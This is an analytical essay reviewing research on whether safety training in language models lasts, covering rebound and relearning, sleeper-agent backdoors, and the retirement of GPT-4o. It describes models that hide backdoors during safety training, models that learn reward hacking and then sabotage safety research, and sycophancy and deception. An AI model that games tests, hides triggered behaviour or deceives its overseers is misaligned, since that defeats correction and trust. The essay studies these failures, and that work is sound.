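Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly towards that behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset and saved a copy after each third of it. They then trained an earlier copy to reproduce a later copy's answers (forward) and the later copy to reproduce the earlier one's (back). If the model resists fine-tuning, training forward should be harder than training back. They repeated this with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The training loss (the model's average prediction error) was lower going back in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, for instance,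 it was 0.159 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.202 going forward.

The consistency is impressive, but some of the gaps are tiny, with the smallest at 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss depends on the text as well as the model. If the later copies wrote longer or more varied answers, they would be harder for any model to predict. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would show how much of the gap comes from the text.

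To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (positive film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones (negative reviews or unsafe answers). Models that had seen more good examples started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed and levelled off. They attribute the initial fall to rebound and the levelling-off to resistance, since by then the model was close to its pretrained state.

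Part of the faster fall could reflect a higher starting point, but that would not explain why these models finished lower. The result also fits poorly with the spring analogy, in which a larger alignment dataset should act as a stiffer spring, making the effect of 10,000 good examples harder to undo than that of 1,000.

The rebound was stronger in larger models, across three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in versions of the small model TinyLlama pretrained on more text, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues present the second result as evidence that data volume plays a role, but this evidence is fairly weak because the largest amount was only one and a half times the smallest.

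In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared each fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its pretrained and safety-trained versions. This measures the direction in which a model is changing, which a falling safety score doesn't show. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000. Some examples call for large changes to a model's weights, typically because their target answer is one word where the safety-trained model would write a paragraph.

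Those examples did the most damage, raising the share of harmful requests that Qwen-2.5-7B complied with from 2.1 to 18.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for examples that called for moderate changes. They also left the model closer to its pretrained version, at a distance of 0.14 against 0.18 on a standard measure of how far two sets of predictions differ. Elasticity predicts this result, and here nobody trained the model to be unsafe. But randomly chosen examples left it almost as close, at 0.15. When Bach and colleagues checked whether these examples pushed the model's weights back towards their pretrained values, they found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, and only in the last layer.

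### A rebound that does not depend on pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of the same fragility. They call a model's probability of giving an aligned answer its alignment score, and derive that one step of SFT changes this score by the sum of two forces. The driving force comes from the new training data and raises the score if those data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's current behavior.

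The rebound comes from how SFT works. Each training step raises an answer's probability more if the answer is common in the new data, and lowers it more if the model already gives it a high probability. The model's most probable answers therefore lose the most probability unless the new data keep supporting them. If a model nearly always answers a certain kind of request with the same refusal, training on anything else lowers the probability of that refusal the most.

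The simplest version of the formula covers answers of a single word and assumes that learning one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones. (Huang and colleagues call this the identity kernel.) The alignment score *S* then changes by approximately:

Δ*S* = *η* *S*(1 − *S*) [ Σ(*a* − *b*)*p* − *S* Σ*a*² + (1 − *S*) Σ*b*² ]

Here *η* is the learning rate, and the sums run over all possible answers. For each answer, *a* is its probability when the model responds in an aligned way, *b* is its probability when it doesn't, and *p* is its frequency in the training data. The first sum is the driving force, and the other two terms make up the rebound. Σ*a*² measures how narrow the model's aligned behaviour is. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer and 0.1 if it divides its probability equally among ten answers.

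Suppose a model gives an aligned answer 90 percent of the time, and its misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. It then trains on unrelated text, so the driving force is zero. If the model has one way of refusing, the terms in brackets come to −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ways, they come to −0.08. The alignment score therefore falls about 11 times as fast in a model with one way of refusing as in a model with ten, although both started out equally safe.

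Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by training models to refuse harmful requests, using four datasets whose refusals ranged from a single fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. They compared the models at equal levels of safety during later training. Models that had learned less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

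The formula has no term for pretraining. With no driving force, the score settles where the two rebound terms balance. If aligned and misaligned answers are equally narrow, that point is 50 percent, regardless of how the model originally behaved. "Rebound" in elasticity therefore means that the model returns to a particular earlier state, whereas in this formula it means that training on something else weakens whichever habit is currently strongest.

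The formula also implies that deeper training does not always make a reversal faster, because the factor *S*(1 − *S*) is small when a model is almost perfectly aligned or misaligned. If the two kinds of answer are equally narrow, the score falls fastest from about 79 percent and only a tenth as fast from 99 percent. A thoroughly trained model's score would hold steady for a while and then fall more quickly.

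### Relearning after a behaviour seems gone

Huang and colleagues also predicted that training can leave a trace after its effect on behaviour has disappeared. Two models can be equally likely to give an aligned answer but differ in which aligned answers they tend to give. If one was previously trained on a particular set of safe answers, those answers remain relatively likely among its aligned ones. Training it on the same set again should then produce a stronger driving force and faster improvement.

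They tested this in three stages. In the first, a model trained for up to 1,024 steps on one kind of answer, such as safe replies to dangerous questions. In the second, it trained on the opposite kind until its score returned to its level before the first stage. Safety scores had to match that level within half a percentage point. In the third, the model trained on the first stage's data again.

Models trained for longer in the first stage relearned its behaviour faster in the third, although all of them started the third stage with nearly the same score. This held for safe answers, for positive and negative film reviews, and for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared after a few training steps on ordinary good advice but returned after a few on bad advice. In the terms used for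 firms, the second stage had covered the effects of the first without overwriting them.

A pull towards pretraining is not enough to explain this. If opposite training simply returned a model to its pretrained state, models with the same score should also have lost their familiarity with the first-stage data. Huang and colleagues checked this in Gemma-2-2B by measuring how well it still predicted that text. In one run with safe answers, the model gave the tokens an average probability of about 25 percent before the first stage, 32 percent after a first stage of 128 steps and a full reversal, and 35 percent after 1,024 steps and a full reversal. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published log-probabilities.) Pretraining was the same in every case, so it can't explain why the probability was higher after a longer first stage.

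The second stage may account for some of this effect, though. A model that trained longer in one direction may need more training in the other to return to its starting score, so it sees more related text in total. This concern is greatest for film reviews, because training on thousands of negative reviews also makes a model better at predicting positive ones. In that test, most of the improvement had appeared after the shortest first stage, and extra steps added little. Comparing these models with ones that had only the second stage, for the same number of steps, would separate the two explanations. The results for emergent misalignment were also noisier, and familiarity did not rise steadily with the length of the first stage in any of the three runs.

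This trace is good evidence that a model's history may not show in its behaviour. The trace came from ordinary fine-tuning long after pretraining had ended, so it is not evidence for a sensitive period.

### Good and bad dispositions

Neither account treats good dispositions differently from bad ones. They differ over whether it matters which stage a disposition came from.

| Origin of the disposition | Elasticity predicts | Rebound and driving forces predict |
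|---|---|---|
| Good, from fine-tuning | It gives way to pretrained behaviour | Easy to reverse, quick to restore |
| Bad, from fine-tuning | It gives way to pretrained behaviour | Easy to reverse, quick to bring back |
| Good or bad, from pretraining | It tends to return after later training | No prediction |

Huang and colleagues assume that training on one example affects the others in much the same way throughout training. They consider this reasonable for fine-tuning over a limited period but not for pretraining, so their account makes no prediction about dispositions from pretraining.

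Suppose bad data has made a model deceptive. If the data arrived in fine-tuning, both accounts suggest that good examples will correct the behaviour quickly. But according to Huang and colleagues, the model may relapse after very little further bad training, so a clean test result should not reassure the developer much. They recommend varied alignment data, since broad habits are harder to undo than narrow ones. If the deception came from a large part of the pretraining text, elasticity implies that it will tend to return whenever someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. By the same reasoning, good behaviour learned in pretraining should last, which would fit Tice and colleagues' case for alignment pretraining. But their aligned documents made up only about 1 percent of the text, so volume is unlikely to explain why the effect lasted.

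### Larger models

The tests of elasticity and relearning described here used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues found that rebound grew with model size up to 7 billion parameters. If that trend continued, safety training would be more fragile in the largest models. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale.

Google DeepMind's informal report *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares training stages in much more capable models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other training. The SFT-only models scored close to the released ones on all the tests, which covered unsafe answers, needless refusals, choices in ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks.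 The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

The result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT sets most of what remains after standard later training. Like that finding, it doesn't show whether the later stages did little to these traits because the traits were hard to change or because the training wasn't aimed at them. The researchers also didn't reverse a behaviour and then retrain it, so the comparison doesn't test rebound or relearning.

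Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that when a bad trait comes from SFT, filtering out the examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly. Evidently, the trait can also come from SFT examples that the filter misses. A trait that survives filtering may therefore look like a stubborn disposition even though its source is still in the training data.

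## Misbehaviour that safety training removed only in part

A model may still misbehave after safety training for several reasons. It may have learned the behaviour early, during a sensitive period. The safety training may have left out the situations in which the behaviour appears. Or the original training may have been too strong for the safety training to undo. Only the first would resemble imprinting. The remedy is cleaner early data in the first case, more varied safety training in the second, and more of the same safety training in the third.

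### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to do something harmful when a prompt contained a particular cue and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers call such a hidden conditional behaviour a backdoor. The team then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

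*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all of these. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models they had trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even when the researchers then trained models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

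Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors to models that had already finished pretraining, so the backdoors did not come from early training in the sense that matters for imprinting. A gap in coverage probably explains part of the result. If the prompts used in reinforcement learning never include the cue, the model gives no harmful answers to penalize. Adversarial training is meant to close that gap, but it covers only the prompts that testers think of. The findings on size and reasoning are harder to interpret. A larger model may have learned the behaviour more thoroughly, or it may have been better at telling prompts with the cue from those without it.

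### Later attempts at removal

Some later attempts to remove backdoors have gone better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. To remove each one without relying on knowledge of its cue, they planted a second backdoor, then trained the model to behave normally when it met the second cue. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the originals, and training it away removed almost all the rest.

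A correction can therefore work without covering the exact situation that triggers the behaviour, but the similarity of the cues still mattered. When both cues were of the same type, the original behaviour never survived the first step intact, although the old cue sometimes came to trigger the new action. Backdoors planted in groups were harder to remove, and a later backdoor erased only about 36 percent of them. In one corrected model, the researchers also found internal traces of the original cue, another example of what fine-tuning can leave hidden. All these experiments used one fairly small model, so they don't show that the method would work in the large models where Hubinger and colleagues found the most persistence.

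A correction that works at first may also wear off. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, using two versions of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They trained one to choose a wrong exam answer whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to it. They trained the other on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to many unrelated questions.

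They corrected each version with several methods, including SFT and a form of reinforcement learning they call PEARL. In PEARL, some of the model's practice answers begin partway through a bad answer, and the model earns a reward for recovering. The table shows how often each version misbehaved.

| Behaviour | Correction | Before correction | Right after | After unrelated training | After 2,000 bad examples |
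|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong hints | SFT | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Following wrong hints | PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |
| Harmful answers | SFT | 29.5% | 3.8% | Little change | 7.2% |
| Harmful answers | PEARL | 29.5% | 1.0% | Little change | Under 2% |

The behaviour tied to a cue came back more readily than the broad one, even though its correction used examples with the cue, so missing coverage of the cue can't explain the difference. But the two behaviours also differ in other ways. Two thousand examples of following hints teach exactly the behaviour that the test measures, whereas 2,000 examples of insecure code teach harmful answers only indirectly.

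He and colleagues also compared PEARL with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same number of practice answers per prompt. In the version trained on insecure code, PEARL still left less misbehaviour, especially after a lot of renewed bad training. So the content of a correction matters, as well as its amount. But PEARL adds practice at recovering from bad answers, not new kinds of prompt, so the result supports only a broad version of the coverage explanation.

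### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour that survived safety training, so their work did not show that such behaviour could arise by itself. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported misbehaviour that did, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on real coding tasks that a model could pass by fooling the tests, which is called reward hacking. As the models learned to cheat, they also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. The researchers had chosen tasks that allowed cheating and told the models about ways to cheat, but had not trained the models to do any of these other things.

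MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training with chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this eliminated misbehaviour in chat-like tests. But up to 70 percent of the original misbehaviour remained in some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task in several steps, often with software tools.

This is the strongest evidence that gaps in coverage cause persistence. The bad training came at the same point for both kinds of test, so its timing can't explain why the correction worked in one and not the other. The strength of the bad training might explain the difference, because the models had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which are closer to agentic work than to chat. But MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training worked, as we would expect if gaps in coverage were the cause.

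Preventing the cheating also worked, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. With these prompts, the models still learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that the prompt interrupts this association. If they are right, early training determines how far the effects of later bad training spread.

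The evidence on inoculation is mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Inoculated models that learned to cheat scored about the same for misalignment as models that never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues show that the misbehaviour can return when the inoculation prompt is used again. They used such a prompt while training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they tested the model with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of unrelated questions. The reduction of 75 to 90 percent comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, so it may not hold in situations that resemble that prompt.

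Jose and Stastny also tried to break the association before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards it described cheating favourably and kept to that view when challenged. Yet once it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

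In a further experiment, similar documents led the model to associate cheating with particular ethical views, a link it had not made before. Creating a new association was therefore easier than replacing an old one, as imprinting would predict. But the model had seen far more text in pretraining than in these documents, and the old association may have been stronger only for that reason. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment, which would also explain why the scores rose.

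### When good data comes last

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the simplest correction, following bad data with good. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. When a prompt asked for the answer as computer code, 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rare misaligned answers that remained came mostly from such prompts, which the chat examples did not cover.

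Mixing the bad data with good data left much more misbehaviour than training on the bad data first and the good data afterwards. A model trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to 22.3 percent of the questions when they came with the coding prompt, although it seemed well behaved without it. The two experiments did not use matched amounts of data, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that early bad data has an especially lasting effect.

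Good behaviour can disappear in the same way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) studies two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to follow a set of principles. Both had learned from example answers, but one had first been trained on synthetic documents. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on harmless answers unrelated to the principles and measured how often they acted in seriously harmful ways in simulated agentic tasks. At its worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88 percent of its improvement over the original model, while the other had lost 39 percent.

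This experiment comes closest of these to testing whether earlier training lasts longer. But the more durable version was trained more as well as earlier, and the researchers ran the comparison only once. They would need a third version that received the same documents after the example answers to separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

### Ten failures that training reduced

The best evidence that bad dispositions can be corrected comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Each method could train a model for only about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

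The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75 percent of its gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which heavily penalizes uneven results. If a method closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60 percent, but the geometric mean would be zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability.

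The best methods reduced all ten failures and also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the failures in simulated conversations of up to five turns. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 percent on simulated conversations covering all ten failures, close to the 72 percent scored by the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of test to choose its examples, so the comparison somewhat favours the early version.

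Anthropic reports closing 85 percent of the gap for deception. For sycophancy, two runs of the full system, used as baselines for other tests, closed only 23 and 29 percent. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so chance probably raised its score.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters because He and colleagues' SFT-corrected model followed wrong hints nearly twice as often after unrelated training. In a blog post, Chen and colleagues called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized", the term in the paper's title, describes the result better than "reliably".

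The study shows that bad dispositions have no general resistance to correction, at least when researchers can measure them. It also supports the coverage explanation, since methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize. But it can't show whether early dispositions are harder to correct, because the researchers did not know when the models acquired theirs. It also doesn't cover a backdoor with an unknown cue, for which nobody could write benchmarks.

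### Separating the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by varying one condition at a time and keeping the others fixed.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Early learning | When the bad training takes place | More misbehaviour survives correction when the bad training came earlier |
| Gaps in coverage | Which situations the safety training includes | Misbehaviour survives mainly in the situations left out |
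| Strong training | How much bad training the model receives | More misbehaviour survives in every situation, including those the safety training covered |

Timing is the hardest factor to isolate. If two models receive the same correction at the same point in training, the one with the earlier bad training has also had more ordinary training before the correction, which may have weakened the behaviour or entrenched it. Correcting each model after an equal interval removes that difference, but then the corrections come at different stages of training. The same problem arises in separating the effects of a firm's age from those of its founding year. Running the experiment both ways would help, because a result that appears in both is unlikely to come from the interval or the stage of correction alone. The models should also misbehave equally often before the correction, or an effect of how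 strong the behaviour was could be mistaken for an effect of timing.

Coverage is much easier to test. Researchers could train several copies of a model to cheat on coding tasks, then give each the same amount of safety training, using chat for some copies, agentic tasks for others and a mixture for the rest. If coverage is the main cause, agentic safety training should remove the misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in agentic tests, and might leave some in chat. If the misbehaviour persists in agentic tests after all three kinds of safety training, strength is the more likely explanation. The experiment should be affordable, since Jose and Stastny's models usually learned to cheat within 24 training steps.

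## Goblin metaphors and GPT-4o: habits that outlast a release

Most of these experiments used models trained for the purpose. Two episodes at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, involved models already in public use. In the first, a verbal habit persisted through several releases before anyone traced its cause. In the second, OpenAI withdrew a model, then brought it back because users missed it.

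### A reward that favoured goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Nobody was especially alarmed by the increase, which appeared mostly in metaphors.

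The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without that setting.

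The instructions explain part of this difference, but training had made it larger. OpenAI compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest that fits is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. Even with that few, an unaffected reward would produce such a lopsided result only about one time in 75. A coincidence is somewhat more likely than that because OpenAI singled out this reward for standing out from others, but the direction of the bias is not much in doubt. Its size is unknown, because the share of datasets doesn't show how much higher the creature answers scored.

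The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other responses. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if mentions with the instructions tripled from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers, mentions without them might have tripled from 1 to 3. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general style. This is probably right, although some other part of the training could have raised both rates. OpenAI does not report training a second copy without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether the reward was responsible.

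### Copying from one model to the next

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it used creature words like "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. During reinforcement learning, a model writes a large number of practice answers, and developers can reuse some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours goblins, more of the practice answers contain goblins. Some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and training on them makes goblins more common still. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind. (Most of the frogs had a good reason to be there.)

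A habit can pass from one model to the next when the old model's answers stay in the training data, much as new firms preserve an old industry's form by imitating established ones. The habit can then outlast every model that had it, even if a little retraining would have removed it from each of them. This differs from the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, which persist inside one model. A developer who retrains only the current model leaves the old answers in the data, where the next model can learn the habit from them.

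It is less clear that copying caused the increase in GPT-5.5. OpenAI began training that model before it had found the source of the goblins, so it may have used the same faulty reward again, and GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit directly from a condition that still existed. The goblins in its fine-tuning data show that copying was possible, but not how much of the habit came that way. GPT-5.5 could also have inherited the habit from an earlier model's weights, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it started from them.

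Since GPT-5.5 already had the habit, OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to Slashdot, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the instructions for earlier models in the same file had no such ban. The instruction did not change the model's weights, so the model kept the underlying habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references.

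Outsiders could check only the public instruction and users' reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) quotes one user who found that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. The reward scores, training data and usage shares come from OpenAI's analysis of its own product. The company had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, but it chose which figures to publish. Its account of the cause is best read as a well-informed diagnosis that nobody else has been able to repeat.

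### What the two fixes should do

OpenAI removed the faulty reward, which should stop training from producing new goblin metaphors. It also filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, which should keep new models from learning the habit from old examples.

A made-up example shows why both matter. Suppose half of each model's fine-tuning examples are its predecessor's answers, and 100 in every 10,000 of those answers mention goblins. The other half comes from elsewhere, and 1 in every 10,000 of those examples mentions goblins. Each new model first copies the average rate in its data, and then the reward triples that rate. A filter, if there is one, catches 90 percent of the predecessor's answers that mention goblins.

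| Fix | Goblins per 10,000 answers, next model | Goblins per 10,000 answers, third model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 151.5 | 344.6 |
| Reward removed | 50.5 | 13.4 |
| Data filtered | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| Both | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the reward stops goblin mentions from increasing, but the habit takes several generations to fade because each model still learns from the last. Filtering alone works faster here, but with the reward still in place, goblins remain about four times as common in the third model as they would be with both fixes. If the reward multiplied mentions by 30 instead of three, they would keep increasing from one model to the next despite the filter.

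A filter also catches only the words on its list. In November OpenAI was counting uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", and it found the raccoons and pigeons only after a much closer look. If the reward taught the model to make whimsical comparisons in general, a model trained on filtered data might compare bugs to something else. Google DeepMind's filters for bad traits ran into the same difficulty. If the model did switch to other comparisons, counting goblins would make the fix look more complete than it was.

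It is not publicly known whether the fixes worked. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count of goblin mentions for any model after GPT-5.5. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in July 2026, does not mention goblins, but this is weak evidence because the GPT-5.4 entry doesn't either, even though that model mentioned them often. Outsiders could do their own count by sending the same few thousand prompts, without the Codex instruction, to successive models while OpenAI keeps the older ones available to developers.

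### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing its older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace all the others so that users would not have to pick a model for each task. Many users objected, particularly to losing GPT-4o.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, relented the next day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), he promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and said the company would watch usage while it decided how long to offer older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to the following Sunday, but VentureBeat had also reported it by Friday evening. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates a wider restoration to Tuesday, 12 August. From then on, VentureBeat explained,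 every paying user had GPT-4o in the menu by default, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Developers kept their access through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. OpenAI later gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for its o3 model.

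OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users told it they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models, and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it later retired the model because newer models had more personality and more ways to adjust it, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The last figure, 0.1 percent, makes the group sound smaller than it was, since it amounts to 100,000 people in every 100 million users. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted all users and one in 20 paid, 2 percent of those who had the choice used it. They also had to select an old model deliberately while ChatGPT offered them a newer one. Even so, most people who could have kept using GPT-4o evidently stopped within six months.

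### Attachment as a cause of persistence

Some of the people who protested in August probably wanted GPT-4o back only because GPT-5 was broken, not because they were attached to the older model. Altman admitted on 8 August that the component that chose between GPT-5's modes had failed for much of the previous day, which made the model seem "way dumber". These people would have had no reason to want GPT-4o once OpenAI repaired GPT-5.

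Others missed the old model's manner. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the reversal to a backlash against GPT-5's colder persona. One user quoted by Platformer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression with a warmth "that felt... human". Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. In a study described by The Decoder, a researcher named Lai found that many users could not separate a companion's identity from the model behind it. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

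This explains why some users were not satisfied when OpenAI automatically moved their old conversations to newer models after the retirement. A user could keep years of messages and still find the replies sounded like someone else. Fortune (2026) quotes a clinical psychologist, Stephanie Johnson, who expected most healthy users to cope with the loss but thought some could experience a form of grief.

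The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the manner users missed as people-pleasing. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The users most dependent on the model had the strongest reason to fight for its return, so the behaviour OpenAI wanted to correct partly created the demand for the old model. A company that decides what to keep by counting complaints will tend to preserve such behaviour.

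A finished model like GPT-4o keeps its dispositions for as long as somebody runs it, and not because anything in the model resists change. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o one day and offer it again the next without training anything. In an earlier example, from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reversed the latest update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI only had to go back to an earlier version, so the reversal is not evidence that agreeableness is easy to train away. It does show that whether a disposition is available to users depends little on how firmly it is fixed in the model.

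GPT-4o lasted an extra six months because users with an interest in keeping it pressured OpenAI. This is closer to the vested interests in Stinchcombe's account than to imprinting, and it ended much as his account would suggest, when few users were left to object. If early experience had a lasting effect on anyone, it was probably on the users. People who first used ChatGPT with GPT-4o may expect that style from any assistant. Researchers could test this by asking people who started using ChatGPT before and after August 2025 to choose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and a newer model.

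Users may also have carried part of GPT-4o's manner into its successors. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth. Developers reproducing a disposition on purpose would be another way for it to pass between generations. The later models could keep GPT-4o's warmth without its habit of telling people what they want to hear. GPT-4o remained available through the API, so researchers could test this by giving it and the later models the same false claims, in both friendly and neutral settings, and counting how often each model agrees.
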